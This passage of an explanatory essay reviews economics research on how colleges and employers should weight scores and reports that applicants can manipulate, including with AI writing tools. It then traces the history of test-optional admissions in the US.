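and the average squared error is $w^4 + (1-w)^2$. The first term comes from manipulation. It grows quickly because a larger weight makes candidates manipulate more and also makes the college count their manipulation for more. The second term comes from paying too little attention to real differences.

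| Weight | How the college arrives at it | Average squared error | Weight that fits the new data best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits the rule to unmanipulated scores | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | Refits the rule until it stops changing | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The naive weight of 1 does no better here than ignoring the score. Refitting the rule to each new set of applicants eventually leads to a weight of 0.68, which makes the best use of the scores the college receives. But a lower weight would reduce manipulation and so make the scores more informative. A small cut from 0.68 lowers the overall error, because the better scores more than make up for using them slightly less well. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight a college can commit to is always below the weight that refitting leads to,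 even if skill and manipulation ability are correlated.

However, the college has to keep the weight at 0.59 after announcing it, even though its statisticians will recommend 0.74 based on the new data. As with lotteries, a college with many competitors has even less reason to keep the weight low. Frankel and Kartik infer that admissions become less accurate as colleges compete more.

Giving the manipulable score less weight helps a poorly coached candidate against well-coached rivals, although it may not raise the candidate's own reward. Suppose one candidate has an honest score 2 above average and manipulation ability 1 below average, while a rival is 1 above average on both. At a weight of 1, the rival's reward is larger by 1. The difference falls to 0.25 at a weight of 0.68 and to 0.11 at 0.59. But lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 also reduces the first candidate's own reward, measured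 from the average, from 0.90 to 0.83.

Skill and manipulation ability are probably correlated in admissions, because money pays for good schools as well as coaching. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 would halve the smallest achievable error to 0.15 and raise the best weight slightly, to 0.61. Manipulation then does less damage to accuracy, because well-coached candidates also tend to be better prepared. The smaller error doesn't help a well-prepared candidate who had no coaching.

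The advice can reverse if the ability to manipulate is itself useful, for instance because people who study well for tests also study well for university exams. If that ability made up more than about 38% of what the college cares about, and the honest score made up the rest, the best weight on the manipulable score in the uncorrelated example would be higher than the one that refitting leads to.

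### Which features to trust less

Most decisions combine several features, some easier to manipulate than others. A borrower can spread spending across several credit cards to use a smaller share of each card's limit, but can't quickly lengthen their credit history. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies a company that combines such features into one score for a lender. The company can commit to a formula, but the lender can interpret the score as it likes.

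The company can't just lower every weight, because the lender would notice that scores had become too timid and react more strongly to them. The best formula therefore puts less weight on some features than a prediction from the same data would, and more on others. If the features' errors are unrelated to one another, the order depends on

$$\tau_j = \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon,j}^3}{\sigma_{\delta,j}},$$

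where $\sigma_{\varepsilon,j}$ is the standard deviation of the error in feature $j$ before manipulation and $\sigma_{\delta,j}$ is the standard deviation of people's ability to manipulate it. The lower this ratio, the further the weight falls below the one that would best fit the data. A feature gets a low ratio if people differ widely in their ability to manipulate it, but also if it is very accurate. Accurate features carry a lot of weight, which attracts manipulation. They still get more weight in absolute terms than less accurate features that are equally open to manipulation.

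The improvement can be very small. In Ball's example with two equally accurate features, people's ability to manipulate one feature varies up to twice as much as their ability to manipulate the other. At that extreme, a lender who saw both features would give them weights of about 0.34 and 0.28, while the best score uses 0.35 and 0.27. By Ball's formulas, using the best score reduces the average squared error by less than 0.2%. A lender who could commit to its own decisions would put less weight on both features, but this would still reduce the error by only about 0.6%. The gain is larger when manipulation distorts the data more, as in the scholarship example, where commitment reduces the error by about 9%. Ball also mentions a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it.

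### When manipulation ability varies widely

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight on the score falls towards zero as differences in manipulation ability grow. They consider only rules in which the reward rises at a constant rate with the score, so another kind of rule might still get some useful information from it. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Pengyu Qian and Sophie Yu prove that once these differences are large enough, no rule can, even one that uses lotteries.

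In their model, an employer has a fixed number of jobs and sees each applicant's credentials, such as qualifications and work history. Applicants also have a hidden quality that matters for the job and a hidden manipulation ability that doesn't. They can submit a report about their hidden quality, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment. An honest report is free, but exaggerating hidden quality by an amount $d$ costs $c(d/\theta)$, where $\theta$ is manipulation ability and a job is worth 1. The best rule maximises the value of the people hired minus what applicants spend on exaggeration.

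Consider two applicants with the same credentials. One has higher hidden quality, and the other has higher manipulation ability. The weaker applicant can always copy the stronger one's report, which limits how differently any rule can treat them:

$$\text{difference in hiring chances} \le c\!\left(\frac{\text{difference in hidden quality}}{\text{difference in manipulation ability}}\right).$$

Suppose $c(u) = u^2$ and the stronger applicant is ahead by 1 in hidden quality. If the weaker applicant is ahead by 2 in manipulation ability, the stronger applicant's chance can be at most 25 percentage points higher. If the lead in manipulation ability is 10, the limit is 1 percentage point.

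As manipulation ability varies more between applicants, such large leads become typical. Qian and Yu assume that, among people with equal credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality, so weaker applicants are as likely as stronger ones to have such a lead. On average, hidden quality then hardly affects who is hired, and the best rule approaches one that ranks people by credentials alone. They call this strategic feature collapse.

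The collapse happens when the range of manipulation ability widens, say from between 1 and 2 to between 1 and 101. A new tool that helps everyone equally doesn't cause it. If the range shifts to between 100 and 101, the employer can raise its requirements and learn about as much as before. So in this model, the arrival of AI writing tools matters less than whether they make applicants more unequal, and the evidence on AI-written applications is inconclusive on that.

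### An optional report for those who would otherwise lose

Qian and Yu show how to keep most of the small benefit that reports can still provide. The employer hires people whose credentials are above a cutoff without asking for a report. People below the cutoff may submit one, and the employer hires those whose reports meet a very high standard. To make room for them, the employer raises the cutoff slightly.

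The report works because manipulation ability has an upper limit. The employer sets the standard just beyond what the best manipulator with mediocre hidden quality would find worth reaching. Anyone who meets it must therefore have high hidden quality, but they must also be close to the best at manipulation. An excellent applicant with weak credentials and little manipulation ability gets nothing from this route.

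In one of Qian and Yu's examples, credentials $p$ and hidden quality $x$ are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, an applicant is worth $p + 4x$, and the employer hires half of all applicants. In a version where manipulation ability among those below the credential cutoff runs from 10 to 20, an applicant with credentials of 0.4 and the highest possible hidden quality passes only if their manipulation ability is above 19.55. About 4.5% of such applicants meet that bar, and the optional route fills about 0.7% of the jobs.

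In general, if ability runs from $s$ to $2s$ in this group, the value per applicant under the best rule is approximately

$$\frac{11}{8} + \frac{5}{512\,s},$$

where 11/8 is what the employer gets from credentials alone. At $s = 10$, the optional report adds about 0.001. An employer who could see hidden quality directly would gain about 0.385, so the report recovers roughly a quarter of 1% of what is missing.

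A single standard is enough when exaggeration has a quadratic cost. With some other cost functions, the employer does slightly better by also offering a small chance of a job for a weaker report. If manipulation ability has no upper limit at any level of credentials, even the optional report adds almost nothing.

These results describe a limit, which Qian and Yu prove markets can approach arbitrarily slowly. In a numerical example where the best manipulators are only twice as able as the worst, reports still help the employer identify many applicants with high hidden quality. Nobody has measured how widely manipulation ability varies among real applicants with equal credentials, so it is unclear how close any labour market is to collapse.

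### Reports that no longer change who gets hired

An employer who doesn't bear applicants' costs has no strong reason to stop asking for reports when they become useless. Suppose manipulation ability runs from 101 to 102, hidden quality runs from 0 to 1, and the employer hires by credentials but also demands a report of at least 100. With quadratic costs, every applicant with good enough credentials will comply, using up 94% to 98% of what the job is worth to them. The employer hires the same people it would have hired without the reports.

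Qian and Yu prove that this waste can approach the entire value of the jobs to the people who get them. Their example is extreme because hidden quality never matters enough to change who should be hired, so the employer loses nothing by dropping the requirement. A firm could see whether its own situation is similar by checking whether its cover letters or assignments ever change a hiring decision.

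### If the credentials are biased too

Qian and Yu defend their independence assumption with the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a CV with AI is weak evidence of their skill at surgery. They acknowledge that other cases are worth considering, because studies find that AI helps weaker writers most. If the best workers were also the best manipulators, a polished report would remain a good sign, as in Frankel and Kartik's example with a positive correlation. If the worst workers gained most from the tools, reports would become even less useful. The employer couldn't fix this by preferring weak reports, because anyone can submit one without effort.

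Unequal opportunity could produce this harmful correlation. Suppose two applicants have the same degree and internships, but one got the internships through family friends. The other probably has more talent and less money to spend on polishing an application. Among people with equal credentials, those better able to manipulate their reports would then tend to have lower hidden quality. This strengthens the case against using reports, but ranking by credentials would still tie the two applicants, even though the second is probably better.

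Relying on credentials can therefore replace one disadvantage with another. In the running example, with groups of equal size and places for half of all applicants, the college accepts 57.5% of A and 42.5% of B when applicants compete on the manipulable test. Suppose the college switches to a credential that nobody can manipulate but that understates the skill of everyone in B by $d$. The gap in acceptance rates then equals $d$. Members of B gain from the switch only if $d$ is less than 0.15, which is the difference between what A and B can add to their test scores.

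The model also treats credentials as fixed. If employers stop reading cover letters and look only at degrees and internships, families have more reason to pay for those, and credentials that were hard to manipulate may become easier to manipulate.

### Dropping the test

Dropping a test means giving it zero weight. In the scholarship example, this would raise the error from 0.32 to 1. Frankel and Kartik show that ignoring the data is always worse than refitting the rule until it stops changing. Manipulation alone is therefore a weak argument for dropping a test, at least for a college that cares only about accuracy. A better argument is that some good students never take the test.

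Garg and colleagues weigh this loss of applicants against the information a test provides. As before, their college can correct for systematic bias but not for noise. The rest of the application may be noisier for B, for example because admissions officers don't know B's schools and teachers. In that case, a test that measures both groups equally well helps B most, provided B's applicants can take it.

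This example uses their formulas. Skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in two equal-sized groups, A and B. The test's error has a standard deviation of 10 for both groups. The error in the rest of the application has a standard deviation of 7 for A and 14 for B. The college has places for 20% of all potential applicants.

| | Test required, everyone takes it | Test required, a third of B can't take it | No test |
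|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A admitted | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Share of B admitted | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Average skill of those admitted | 61.5 | 60.8 | 59.9 |

If more than about three-quarters of B can take the test, dropping it reduces both B's share of places and the average skill of the students. If the share who can take it is just over a third or lower, dropping it improves both. In between, the college has to choose between a larger share of places for B and higher average skill.

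The most skilled members of B have the most to lose from a test-free policy. When everyone can take the test, a member of B with a skill of 70 has an 85% chance of admission. Without the test, the chance falls to 58%. For an equally skilled member of A, it falls only from 97% to 95%.

These figures assume that the college may adjust its estimates by group. US colleges have not been allowed to do this by race since the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023, though they can still consider an applicant's school or family income. In one of Garg and colleagues' simulations, dropping the test widened the gap in admission chances between equally skilled members of A and B when the college took group membership into account, but narrowed it for the most skilled when the college did not.

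Coaching doesn't appear in this model either. If it made the test noisier, especially for one group, the test would be less useful. In simulations that Garg and colleagues ran with data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure in some cases and worsened every measure in others, depending on access and on how students responded.

Whether a college requires a test also affects its rivals. Suppose a popular college requires a test and a less popular one doesn't, and students know how strong the rest of their application is. The strongest students take the test. Some good students skip it because they are content with a safe place at the less popular college. Some weaker students, who have no chance at the less popular college, take the test as a last resort. The popular college can end up with less skilled students than its rival.

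Garg and colleagues simulated this with students valuing a place at the popular college at 3 and a place at the other at 2. When the test cost students 0.5, both colleges did best by requiring it. When it cost 2, both dropped it, although the popular college would have had better students if both had kept it. Lowering the cost of the test may therefore do more than telling colleges to require it. This supports paying for the test and holding it during school hours.

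### Why a college might prefer not to see scores

Under a test-optional policy, applicants decide whether to submit a score. Such policies are puzzling because a college that dislikes test scores can collect them and give them little weight. In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023) cite their own proof that, under broad conditions, a college that can commit to any use of scores never gains by making them optional. The result holds even if preparation costs some students more than others, but not if some can't afford to take the test at all.

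Their explanation is that colleges want to avoid criticism. Alumni, parents, the press and the courts may object when a college rejects someone with a high score and accepts someone with a low one. If nobody sees the scores, these groups have less to object to.

Suppose that scores in a group of applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the public thinks the college should accept those above 40. The college wants to accept the whole group, perhaps because they are good fencers. If scores are visible, each acceptance below 40 draws criticism in proportion to the shortfall, which averages 8 points across the whole group. If scores are hidden, the public knows only that the average is 50, and it has no complaint because that is above 40.

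Letting applicants withhold scores can also help a college reject people the public would want admitted. If the college wants only those above 60, it can treat everyone without a score as if they had scored 60, and reject them. Applicants below 60 then have no reason to submit. Because these applicants average 30, the public agrees with rejecting them as a group, even though it would have wanted those between 40 and 60.

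Optional testing therefore helps groups that the college favours more than the public does, and hurts groups that it favours less. Poor applicants gain if the college is more generous to them than the public would be. But it also protects preferences for athletes and the children of alumni, which account for much of the richest applicants' advantage at Ivy-Plus colleges. In a 2022 survey that Dessein and colleagues cite, only 25% of Americans thought family ties to a college should play even a minor part in admissions, while 85% thought test scores should play some part.

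Many colleges promise not to penalise applicants who withhold their scores. A college can keep this promise by assuming that these applicants have the average score for people with similar grades and backgrounds. Anyone who scored below that average then does better to withhold. Dessein and colleagues find that applicants with low scores and otherwise strong applications gain from this policy, while some with middling scores and applications lose. If money helps applicants produce strong applications, some of the gains will go to rich applicants with low scores.

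Colleges may have other reasons for making tests optional. Students may prefer colleges that don't require a test. A college may want to convince applicants that scores don't matter much, or stop its own admissions officers from relying on them too heavily. Optional testing also raises the average score a college can report, because applicants with low scores withhold them, and this can improve its ranking.

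### Tests dropped and restored

In 2019, a third of the more than 900 US colleges that used the Common Application, a shared admissions form, did not require test scores. During the pandemic, that share rose to 95% in the 2021–22 season. Dessein and colleagues cite research showing that applicants strategically withheld low scores and also considered the rest of their application, the college's selectivity and the wording of its policy. Fewer than half of those who applied early in autumn 2022 reportedly submitted a score.

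More people may apply when a university stops requiring a test. After the University of California, Berkeley, dropped its requirement for the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, total graduate applications rose by 19% compared with 2019–20. Applications from underrepresented minorities rose by 42% for doctoral programmes and 82% for academic master's programmes. These figures cover applications, not admissions, and the pandemic may have contributed to the increases.

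Effects on who gets in seem to be smaller. According to Dessein and colleagues, a 2022 review by Dynarski and colleagues concluded that test-optional policies before the pandemic had done little to increase diversity or applications. Borghesan used data on US students to simulate a ban on the SAT. Garg and colleagues report that the simulated ban slightly increased the number of low-income students and had almost no effect on the number from underrepresented minorities. Dessein and colleagues report that it also lowered the quality of students at top colleges.

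Test-optional policies may have contributed to the widening admission gap that Lee and colleagues found between applicants with and without fee waivers, though supporters hoped the policies would narrow it.

MIT was among the first colleges to require scores again, starting with the 2022–23 admissions cycle. It argued that scores help it find disadvantaged students who are ready for its courses but whose schools don't offer advanced classes. Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins later restored their requirements. In Dessein and colleagues' model, a college that has promised not to penalise missing scores is better off requiring tests if it faces little public pressure, or if it largely agrees with the public about whom to admit.

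The University of California, by contrast, agreed in a lawsuit settlement to stop considering SAT and ACT scores in admissions and scholarship decisions. It did so even though its own task force had found in 2020 that the scores predicted success even after accounting for high school grades, and predicted it better for underrepresented students.

Despite these reversals, most US colleges were still test-optional as of November 2024, according to Dessein and colleagues. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Garg and colleagues still describe colleges moving in both directions. The effects of restoring a test are also hard to isolate. MIT restored its requirement shortly before the Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, so a change in its mix of students after 2023 could be due to the ruling, the test or the end of the pandemic. A clearer answer would require comparing applicants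 and admitted students by family income at colleges that restored tests and at similar colleges that did not, over the same years.
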